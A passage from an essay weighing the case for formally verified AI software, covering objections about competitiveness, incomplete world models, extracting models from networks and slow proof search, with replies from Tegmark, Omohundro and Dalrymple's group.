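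The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software, but argues that this is no substitute for other work on AI safety, partly because developers who gave up generally capable AI for verified software would fall behind. Tegmark and Omohundro answer that the verified code should perform as well as the network it replaces. The circuits that Kresse and colleagues verified support this for small tables of data. But these circuits and the simple algorithms in *Opening the AI black box* do far less than a general-purpose AI system, so they don't show whether verified code could match one.

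A further objection is that the world is too messy for strong proofs. According to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, collecting accurate enough data about the state of the world would be very hard.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which would weaken the guarantee by an appropriate amount. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This last argument does not address the extraction problem. It shows at most that a network could contain such a model, but a proof requires the model in a form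 that people can check.

A model of human behaviour may not be both readable and accurate. One solution is to describe a range of possible behaviours and prove that the system is safe for all of them. A wider range is more likely to include what people actually do, but it makes the proof harder to find.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, because a computer has only finitely many states. But a proof can exist and still take too long to find. The solver ran out of time on German Credit before it could determine whether the networks were fair.

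Both groups suggest starting with systems whose requirements are easy to state, such as a computer that no one can log in to without valid credentials. The office doors would also be a good candidate. If the permit rule alone controlled the locks, the proof that no door opens without a permit would need no theory of biology or human behaviour, though it would still depend on the office keeping accurate permit records.
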